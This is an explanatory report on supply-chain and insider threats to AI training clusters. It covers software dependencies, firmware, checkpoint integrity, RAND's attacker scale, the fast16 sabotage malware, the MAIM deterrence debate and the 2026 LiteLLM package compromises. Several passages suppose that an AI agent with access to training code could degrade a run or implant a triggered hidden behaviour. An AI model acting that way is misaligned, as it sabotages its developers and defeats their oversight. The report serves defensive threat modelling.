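# Supply-chain and insider attacks on AI training infrastructure through malicious software updates

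## How an AI training run depends on software, hardware and people

An AI training run is a long computation that turns a large body of text and other data into a model. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to a user's input. For the largest models, the computation takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators, most of which are graphics processors (GPUs). No developer writes all the software or makes all the hardware for such a run, so the finished model depends on code, chips and services from many outside suppliers, and on everyone inside the company who can change them.

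A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a supplier's software, hardware or service, often as an update that the victim installs willingly. An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else has taken over. The categories can overlap, because an engineer who tampers with their employer's product is an insider at that company and also a supply-chain attacker against the customers who use the product.

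*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the storage zone holds data and models. Users and outside data enter through the access zone, while administrators run everything from the management zone. A single job uses most of these zones, but it starts outside the data centre, on a developer's computer.

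### From a laptop to a container image

A training run begins as a program that reads a batch of data, has the model predict each next word, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. One round is called a step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of them. A developer edits the program on a laptop and sends the changes to a code repository, a shared store that keeps every past version. Anyone with write permission there can change what the cluster will later run, although many companies require a colleague's approval first. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count autonomous agents among the insiders.

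The program can be fairly short because it relies on dependencies, which are outside software that a program needs to run or be built. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, is a direct dependency of many training programs. PyTorch has its own dependencies, which have further dependencies, and engineers call these indirect dependencies transitive. Much Python software comes from PyPI, a public package registry to which anyone can upload. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects.

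A package's maintainers can change it, and so can anyone who obtains their credentials. The change arrives through a package manager, which downloads whatever versions the program's list of requirements permits. If the list permits a given version "or newer", the next build can include a new release that nobody at the company chose. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, but an automated build can fetch a new release within minutes.

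The next component is the build system, the machines and scripts that turn source code into installable software. For a training job, it usually produces a container image, a single package that holds the program, its dependencies and most of the surrounding system software, so that every server runs the same thing. The engineers who maintain the build system can change any image it produces. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, note that build systems also hold the credentials for package registries and production clusters. An attacker who controls a build system can insert code into its output, which will still carry a valid signature.

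Container images also depend on outside suppliers. Developers commonly start from a base image that a chip maker such as NVIDIA publishes, then add layers. When NVIDIA patches the base, every image built on the new version inherits the change, whether it is used for training or for answering users. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no single list shows the full contents of the resulting image.

A cluster can check the files it receives with two basic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If one character of the file changes, the hash changes, so two people with matching hashes can be confident that they hold the same file. A digital signature is a mark made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. Neither tool shows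 whether the file is harmless. A company that accepts a dependency only if it matches a fixed hash will get the same file every time, even if that file was malicious from the start. A provenance record shows where a file came from by tracing the software back to its source and build steps.

### On the cluster

A scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes, finds free servers and starts the image on them. Cluster administrators control the scheduler, so they can decide what runs where. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. Each server has eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and Slurm schedules jobs on a fleet shared with other workloads. The team wrote its own tool to launch, stop and recover runs. It treats automatic restarts as routine and reserves the word "intervention"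 for a deliberate human change to a run's configuration, data or code. In one planned change, after 210,000 steps, the team moved its biggest model to a new mixture of training data and discarded the optimizer state, a running record of recent adjustments to the weights. The team could not have done this under a rule that nothing may change once a run has begun.

The driver sits beneath the container and lets the operating system control the accelerator. The chip maker writes it and the administrators install it. According to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*, the company releases two production branches each year and gives each one quarterly bug fixes and security updates for a year. At least one new release will therefore usually come out during a three-month run. Installing it is risky even when the supplier is honest, because a driver that does arithmetic slightly differently can change how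 training converges, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe.

Firmware is software that is stored on a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. Drives, network cards and power supplies all have their own. The most powerful firmware runs on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board. Administrators can use this controller to restart a machine, change its boot settings and install other firmware remotely, whatever the operating system is doing. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, because malicious firmware can bypass many ordinary security controls and survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

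Suppliers of server components are easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers one server model, lists components from eight makers besides NVIDIA: Delta, LiteOn, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. The server's buyer has a contract with NVIDIA but probably not with most of the others. Administrators download the firmware in a combined archive from NVIDIA's support portal and can install it over the management network. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* states that new firmware takes effect only after a reset or a power cycle, and that a few components require the server's mains power to be cut.

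Accelerators in different servers have to combine their results over the network at every training step, so a fault in a switch affects the whole job. Switches, network cards and power shelves run their own versioned software, and all three appear in the component list that NVIDIA publishes for its GB200 rack. Network engineers and equipment makers can change this software, and the people who wrote the training program may never find out.

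Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies from which training can resume. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training systems, says a checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state and the seeds of the random-number generators. The K2 Team's cluster writes a checkpoint about every 250 steps, keeps one usually every 5,000 steps and deletes the rest over time. A scheduled job also uploads completed checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service. The team publishes its models, so it has little to lose from a leak. A company with secret weights that used the same arrangement would regularly send its most valuable file to another firm's computers, using credentials assigned to a script.

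A checkpoint's hash proves less than the hash of an ordinary program. An independent party can often rebuild a program from the same source code and tools and get an identical file. Training does not repeat exactly, because small differences in the order of arithmetic accumulate over the steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but provides no information about the process that made it. If an attacker tampers with the run itself, the resulting checkpoint will still have a valid hash.

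### The size of the software supply chain

Cesarano and Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, also tried to measure how much outside software an AI system contains. They listed the jobs involved in such a system, from collecting data to serving answers, and asked a language model to propose open-source projects for each. They kept the 48 projects for which a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documented production use, and traced what each one depends on using the projects' own package managers.

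| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Open-source projects in the reference system | 48 |
| Direct dependencies that the projects declare | 4,664 |
| Packages after following every further dependency | 11,508 |
| Lines of code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million |
| Further lines in the packages they draw in | 309 million |

An operator receives nearly four lines of code it did not choose for every line it chose. About three-fifths of the code in the 48 projects (51 million lines) belongs to shared infrastructure such as container software, monitoring and build tools. A compromise of this shared code can affect data preparation, training and serving at once.

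As an estimate for a training cluster, the count is too high in some respects because it includes software for serving models to users, which a cluster used only for training can leave out, and because much of any package never runs in a given job. It is too low in others because it omits the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++, as well as GPU drivers and other links that form only while a program is running. It is still safe to say that there are thousands of packages, more than any team could read. Data and ready-made models pose the same difficulty. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet such outside resources fully.

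### Four kinds of harm

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these properties to AI and divides attacks on integrity into two types, giving four harms in total.

Theft is a loss of confidentiality. An attacker may steal the weights, the training data or the methods, as well as the passwords and keys that give access to them. An attacker can copy a checkpoint without disturbing the run, so a smooth run is not evidence that the weights are safe.

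Stoppage, the loss of availability, takes little to cause, since the failure of one GPU can halt an entire job, according to *MoFa*. Staff notice at once, but they may well misread the cause, because a few interruptions caused by a saboteur would be hard to distinguish from the many that happen anyway. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of operations on a 504-GPU cluster, cites a run on about 16,000 GPUs that was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours.

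Silent degradation makes the model worse or slows progress without stopping the run. Banerjee and Aarne call the damage to the model "model sabotage" and think it is relatively easy to detect with performance monitoring and capability tests. That is true of a large loss of ability, but a small one is harder to detect because the developer of a new model has no unsabotaged copy to compare it with. Training runs also have setbacks without sabotage. The K2 Team rolled its largest model back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training, the first and longest stage. Defective chips can also cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no error, which may look just like sabotage from the outside. Banerjee and Aarne exclude from their analysis bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow a developer down, though they consider them quite plausible.

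Banerjee and Aarne call implanted behaviour "model subversion". The model works normally but also does something for the attacker, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. According to the TrojAI report, such behaviour stays dormant in normal testing until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about poisoned training data, but an attacker who controlled the training software could also implant the behaviour. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how a rogue employee or AI model could corrupt the training code, the data or the AI-based evaluators that shape the next generation of models.

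In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) compares the data components of AI systems with existing security standards and finds that access controls, monitoring and encryption already address many of the risks, including theft. Those controls cannot address poisoned data or hidden behaviours in a model, which he argues need new protections.

### An invented cluster

Developers rarely publish their costs, so the example used here to price these harms is invented. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators, eight to a server, spends 90 days on a training run of 100,000 steps. If each accelerator costs $2 an hour, the cluster costs $32,000 an hour, or $768,000 a day, and the run costs about $69 million. That total excludes staff, data and the commercial value of finishing on time.

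Each step lasts about 78 seconds and costs about $690. The step count is a round number on the low side. The K2 Team's largest model took 450,000 steps of pre-training, and four of its smaller ones took 1.1 million each. At the interruption rate that *From Detection to Recovery* cites, the invented run would be interrupted about 700 times. Saving a checkpoint every 250 steps, as the K2 Team did, would leave 5.4 hours between saves. That is longer than the average gap between interruptions, so the operator would have to save far more often.

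The same prices apply to downtime for defensive work. NVIDIA estimates that updating a DGX B200 server from the previous firmware package to version 26.07.1 takes 69 to 85 minutes for the main components and another 11 for the GPU tray. If the invented cluster consisted of these servers and updated them all at once, the idle time would cost between $42,000 and $51,000, excluding restarts and any servers that failed to come back online.

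## Deciding which attackers and which kinds of harm to plan for

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want and what access they start with. An operator needs one because security measures cost money and slow people down, and a measure that stops one attack may not stop another. For example, encrypting checkpoints makes the weights harder to steal but does not stop an engineer from editing the training program. For a training cluster, choosing a threat model means deciding which pairs of attacker and harm to plan for, such as a criminal who steals weights or a state that secretly sabotages a training run.

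### RAND's scale of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which a system reaches if it can probably stop attackers of that capacity.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
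| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND (2024) puts insiders in the same category as crime syndicates because it expects a robust defence against either to need a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they already have access. A company that aims only for SL2 therefore leaves insiders out of its plan, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

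AI agents fit the scale poorly because it measures attackers by headcount and budget. An agent with permission to edit training code has an insider's access, which suggests OC3, but it may know more about software than the typical disgruntled employee, and many copies of it can run at once.

The levels differ greatly in how much outside software they allow. At SL1, staff check that software is reputable before adopting it. At SL3, the company also keeps an inventory of all software and expects its suppliers to be as secure as it is. At SL5, software comes only from the company or from an extremely reliable source, a rule that would exclude most of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

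RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. It defined the level cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) keeps that aim and tries to turn it into requirements for data centres.

### Which attacks the experts thought feasible

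RAND interviewed 32 experts and combined their opinions into scores for 38 attack methods. A score of 1 means a single attacker has up to a 20% chance of success against a single target. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance above 80%. These are the scores for the main supply-chain and insider methods.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
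| Tampering with services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code in the company's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with machine-learning components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through a supplier that holds company information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy in a job at the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

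The chance of an attacker getting in through outside code rises most between OC2 and OC3, from 20–40% for a lone professional to 60–80% for a crime syndicate. Placing a spy is a method states use, so a company that screens job applicants for foreign agents is already planning for OC4 or above.

A low score can still mean a high overall risk if many attackers try. If ten opportunists try independently, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

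RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, and it counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. Both assumptions raise the scores, so the chance of a completed theft from a well-defended developer would be lower. The experts also disagreed considerably about supply-chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders, and they disagreed more about states than about less capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

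*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, asked 20 experts how an attacker might steal the techniques behind a model. They rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs, whereas the 2024 panel had given amateurs the lowest score. They considered hardware attacks much harder for OC1 and OC2, because tampering with hardware takes physical access or contacts at a manufacturer. The change since 2024 may partly reflect the method, since the later study concerned a different asset and converted yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale. Its explanation is still persuasive: open-source software is easy to tamper with, and several attacks suited to amateurs succeed through the victim's mistakes, such as exposed passwords.

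### When the aim is sabotage

The 2024 scores cover only the theft of weights. RAND excluded attacks on a model's integrity and availability, and it also excluded the poisoning of training data because a thief is unlikely to need it. The scores are still of some use for assessing sabotage. A malicious dependency enters a cluster in the same way whatever its author wants, so the chance of getting in should be similar, although the attacker's next steps are different.

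A thief has to copy out terabytes of data to steal a leading model's weights, and several of RAND's measures limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Copying two terabytes over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives the operator time to notice. A saboteur may need to bring in only a few changed lines of code, which limits on outgoing data do not prevent. Even the isolated network that RAND recommends for SL5 has to accept new software occasionally.

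A company also has to consider different people for sabotage than for theft. To prevent theft, it reduces the number of staff who can read the weights, and some of RAND's experts wanted that number in the low tens. To prevent sabotage, it has to consider everyone who can change the training code, the data, the dependencies or the machines, including people at suppliers who have never seen the weights. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training, and its complaint did not involve theft.

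Sabotage also has to happen before or during the training run, while a thief can wait until training is over because the weights are worth stealing for as long as the model is useful. Someone degrading a run has to stay hidden until it ends, because an operator who notices can return to a clean checkpoint and carry on. Theft succeeds once the weights have been copied out, even if the operator finds out the next day.

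Motive further narrows the list of likely attackers. Criminals can sell stolen credentials or demand a ransom for a halted cluster, but they earn nothing by making a model slightly worse unless someone pays them to. States, commercial rivals, resentful employees and AI agents pursuing their own aims are more likely to degrade a model this way.

### fast16: sabotage by wrong answers

One example of silent degradation is malware from about 2005 that altered the results of engineering and physics simulations without stopping them. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published an analysis of it, *fast16*, in April 2026. The malware spread from machine to machine across a network, so it was not a supply-chain attack, but an operator of a training cluster would find this kind of effect the hardest to notice.

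SentinelLABS recovered two main components, with build dates in July and August 2005. One was a driver that loaded when Windows started and intercepted programs as the computer read them from disk. If a program was of the kind it targeted, the driver changed some of the program's instructions in memory. The installed program was genuine, so checking its hash or signature before installation would have found nothing wrong.

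The driver considered only programs that carried the marks of Intel's compiler, and it compared those with 101 rules. Most of the rules redirected a program's flow, as much other malware does. One inserted a block of pure arithmetic that rescaled the numbers in three of the program's internal arrays, which altered its later calculations. When SentinelLABS tested the rules on a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more, and those were precision tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics.

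The other component, which SentinelLABS calls the carrier, could install the driver and copy itself to other Windows machines that had weak or default administrator passwords. It did not install itself where it found any of a list of security products, unless its operators overrode that check.

An engineer who doubts a result may repeat the calculation on another machine. If fast16 had infected that machine too, the second answer would be wrong in the same way and would appear to confirm the first. SentinelLABS believes the attackers spread the malware to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility", and points out that a check on a separate system would have exposed the errors. The code shows that the malware could spread and carry the driver with it, but the attackers' reason for spreading it is an inference, though a convincing one.

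The target is less certain. The closest matches were LS-DYNA 970 (crash simulation), PKPM (structural analysis of buildings) and MOHID (water modelling), but SecurityWeek noted that SentinelLABS had yet to identify the exact program files. The case that Iran was the target rests on public reports linking LS-DYNA to Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. However, LS-DYNA is a well-known commercial product, and SentinelLABS names no victim and no calculation that fast16 falsified. The build dates show when programmers compiled the code, which may not be when anyone used it.

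The evidence about who wrote fast16 comes mainly from a leak. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with instructions on which to leave alone and when to withdraw. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA therefore knew about fast16 and did not want its operators to worry about it, but it could have written the same note about an ally's tool. SentinelLABS also found markings in fast16 from an old Unix system for tracking versions of source code, which it associates with government and military programmers, but many countries employ such programmers.

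Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says that its operators deployed it against Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis of the code that altered the simulations, treats both the Iranian target and American or Israeli involvement as plausible. The published evidence fits Reversemode's more cautious reading better.

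fast16 shows that someone could build a tool for silent sabotage two decades ago, but it is weaker evidence that the same approach would work on a training run. Its creators could tailor their rules to a commercial program that stayed the same for long periods. An AI developer edits its training program all the time, so rules written for one version could soon stop matching, although the outside libraries it relies on change more slowly. Training also tolerates small errors, so a saboteur would need an error large enough to harm the model but small enough to pass for an ordinary setback.

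The trick with the second machine is easier to use against AI training, because an operator who repeats a suspicious step on another server will get the same wrong answer if the fault is in the container image that both servers run.

### Whether states will sabotage rivals' AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that powerful states will sabotage any rival AI project that seems to threaten their survival. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

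Hendrycks and Khoja's argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless, and no rival could rely on a promise that it would not. The most likely path to superintelligence, in this account, is AI that does AI research with no human involvement, which could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Rivals would therefore want to act early, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could, because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most developers have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company would rather spend on staying ahead.

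This argument combines a prediction that states will attempt sabotage with a recommendation that governments turn the threat into a stable form of deterrence, with understood limits, graduated responses and inspections. Most of the published dispute is about the recommendation, but a cluster operator mainly needs to know whether the prediction is right.

Much of the criticism concerns what states can observe. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why a state might misjudge a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Research takes place in many laboratories, often across several sites. Finally,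 spying on a project also makes it possible to steal from it, so monitoring could itself raise tensions.

Arnold fears false alarms as well as missed warnings. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake the purchase for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. Each side would have a reason to strike first, knowing that the other might attack by mistake. A company cannot exclude states from its threat model just because it has no plans to build superintelligence, since a foreign government may believe that it does.

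Other critics doubt that sabotage would achieve its purpose. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, starts its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium backed by air strikes on rogue data centres. That proposal assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and that interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja report a related objection from David Abecassis, who thinks automated research might reach its goal within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene.

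Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could pull decisively ahead when they are only months apart. They also doubt that a victim could reliably identify its attacker and retaliate, as nuclear deterrence requires. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of attack might not deter anyone, because a state that abandons its project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the project. They add that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks and then escalation.

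In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is a danger but say the race to superintelligence would create it with or without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Retaliation and attribution are unnecessary in their view, because the saboteur aims to disable a project before it succeeds rather than punish anyone afterwards. Even a threat that fails to stop a rival forces it to spend money on protection instead of research.

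The reply is more convincing about why a state might attack than about how. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. An agency could therefore take an interest in a training cluster without accepting any theory about superintelligence. But they cite no case in which a state has sabotaged an AI project, and their evidence that data centres are vulnerable applies more to attacks that stop a training run than to attacks that degrade it unnoticed.

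Stoppage and silent degradation serve different purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use small acts of sabotage as warnings. A warning works only if the victim notices it, so a state with that aim would choose stoppage. Silent degradation suits a state that wants to slow a rival without a confrontation, which is closer to what fast16 seems to have been for. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation, which an operator working towards SL5 might be doing.

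### What the public record can reveal

Unlike the attacks in this debate, most publicly known attacks on software suppliers are carried out by criminals who want credentials. The malicious releases in 2026 of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, are an example. An operator who planned only for attacks like these would prepare for theft and ignore covert sabotage.

The public record is biased towards attacks that are easy to see. Thousands of people can inspect a malicious package on a public registry, and stolen credentials often come to light when someone uses them. If a saboteur degrades one company's training run, only that company can notice. It may blame a bug, or it may discover the sabotage and keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

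The history of fast16 supports them. Someone uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, almost a decade before SentinelLABS explained what it was. The name had been public since the 2017 leak. In 2026 only one antivirus product flagged the file, and with limited confidence. In July 2026 SentinelLABS turned its investigation into a test of whether AI models can do such an analysis on their own. If they can, searching old collections of malware will take much less work, and more cases may surface.

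If covert operations are rarely discovered, the absence of public cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose that ten operations have succeeded and that each independently has a probability *d* of becoming public. The chance that all ten stay secret is (1 − *d*)¹⁰. If *d* is 50%, that chance is about 0.1%, so the absence of public cases would be strong evidence that the ten operations never happened. If *d* is 5%, the chance is about 60%, and the evidence would be weak. Nobody knows *d* for sabotaged training runs, but an operation that stayed hidden for two decades suggests that it could be low. That is a reason to keep states in the threat model, but it is not evidence that any of them has sabotaged a run, because there would also be no public cases if none had tried.

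### Ranking the threats to the invented cluster

The table ranks eight threats by how much access the attacker needs, from least to most, for the invented cluster, whose 90-day run costs about $69 million. Where two threats need similar access, the one that is cheaper for the attacker comes first, and if their costs are also similar, the one that is harder to notice. The attackers' costs follow RAND's categories, although a state that has already built its tools may pay much less for each use. The chances that the operator notices an attack before the run ends are rough judgements.

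| Rank | Attacker and harm | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | Direct loss to the operator | Chance of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminals steal credentials | None at first; one malicious package in a build | $10,000 to $1 million | $768,000 if replacing them halts the cluster for a day | High |
| 2 | An employee degrades the run | Permission to change training code or settings | Almost nothing | Up to $69 million | Low if the change is small |
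| 3 | An AI agent implants a behaviour | Permission to change training code or data | Almost nothing | Up to $69 million if only retraining removes it | Medium if the operator logs and reviews its work |
| 4 | An employee steals the weights | Permission to read checkpoints, and a way to move terabytes out | Almost nothing | None to the run; the thief avoids a $69 million computation | Medium |
| 5 | Criminals halt the run for ransom | Administrator control of the scheduler or storage | Up to $1 million | $768,000 a day, plus work since the last checkpoint | Certain |
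| 6 | A state steals the weights | A supplier or insider, and a way to move terabytes out | Up to $10 million | As for theft by an employee | Low |
| 7 | A state degrades the run | Lasting access through a supplier or insider, and close knowledge of the training code | $10 million to $1 billion | Up to $69 million | Very low |
| 8 | A state implants a behaviour | The same, plus knowledge of later training and tests | $10 million to $1 billion | Up to $69 million if only retraining removes it | Very low |

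The cost of sabotage depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. If the operator discovers a degraded run after 30 days and returns to a checkpoint from before the tampering, repeating the work costs about $23 million. A ransom attack that halts the cluster for three days costs about $2.3 million in idle time. The operator of this cluster could reasonably aim for SL3 against theft and an equivalent standard against sabotage, which would address the first five threats. It could not expect to keep out a determined state, but it could make a state's sabotage harder to hide, because a check that catches an employee's unauthorised change to the training code may also catch the same change made by a foreign agency.

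## Letting outside software into the training environment

Credential theft by criminals, the top-ranked threat to the hypothetical cluster, can start with one malicious package in a build. An operator can make this much harder by putting all outside software through a series of checks, called an intake procedure, before it reaches the cluster. A sensible order is to list the components, download them only through an internal mirror, pin each version by its hash, block code that runs during installation, wait some days after release, scan the software, test it in isolation and then promote it to production.

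The two compromises of the LiteLLM library in 2026 are a good test of these steps because PyPI and the company behind the library, also called LiteLLM, both published detailed accounts. An AI developer might use the library to connect its programs to language models, for example when one model grades another's answers or writes training data.

### March 2026: a scanner that could read the publishing keys

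The March compromise began with Trivy, a program that searches software for known vulnerabilities. A hacking group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy when LiteLLM ran it in its build system. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in that build system. It did not fix the version of Trivy it used, it ran every build step in one shared environment, and it kept long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries in that environment. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need for scanning.

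With those credentials, the attackers no longer needed LiteLLM's build system. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes from the early evidence that they uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. The company's source code did not contain the malicious code, which collected cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. In version 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

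A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon then downloaded the package again into an isolated container, confirmed with help from the AI model Claude that it was malicious, and reported it to PyPI (Willison, 2026). The attackers tried to slow the response. According to Proulx (2026), they used a hijacked account on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's source code, to close the public security report, and they also made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

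Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, including 1 hour 19 minutes before anyone reported the problem. PyPI quarantined the versions itself and published a time for each stage, so its figure is probably the best.

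PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours 32 minutes. People and automated builds normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times over that period, so roughly 46% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. There were fewer victims than downloads, because an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

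LiteLLM was one target in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs traces TeamPCP's attacks from Trivy to npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages), then to the internal GitHub of Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, and to Checkmarx, another security company. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group compromised Telnyx, a library for telephone services, and the malicious versions stayed on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI describes the campaign as a cycle in which the attackers use credentials stolen from one project's users to compromise the next project. Security scanners are a good starting point for such attacks because many companies run them automatically on systems with access to valuable credentials.

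### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March compromise. Its *April Townhall Updates* describes separate environments for the stages of a build and a way for users to verify releases. The project also replaced its stored PyPI password with short-lived credentials. These changes addressed the causes of the March compromise, but the next compromise had a different cause.

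On 27 May, someone at the company published a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to LiteLLM's own installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool through which AI agents proposed changes to code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

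On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and take a GitHub access token, a code that works in place of a password. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave full control over every repository, although the agents needed only to propose changes. It also bypassed two-factor authentication, because GitHub had issued it after the owner logged in. The attacker then captured two engineers' tokens by running jobs in LiteLLM's repositories. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the attacker deleted the records of those jobs within minutes.

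On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline build from a lookalike repository. The first attempt failed because only a few people could approve changes to the pipeline. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off this protection and made the change.

A release normally also required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule, so keeping it might only have made the attack easier to notice.

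The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at Upwind, reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, just under two hours after publication. The attacker's release also included LiteLLM's official container images, which had been safe in March. The images stayed up until 14:20 while LiteLLM woke the staff with access to the container registry.

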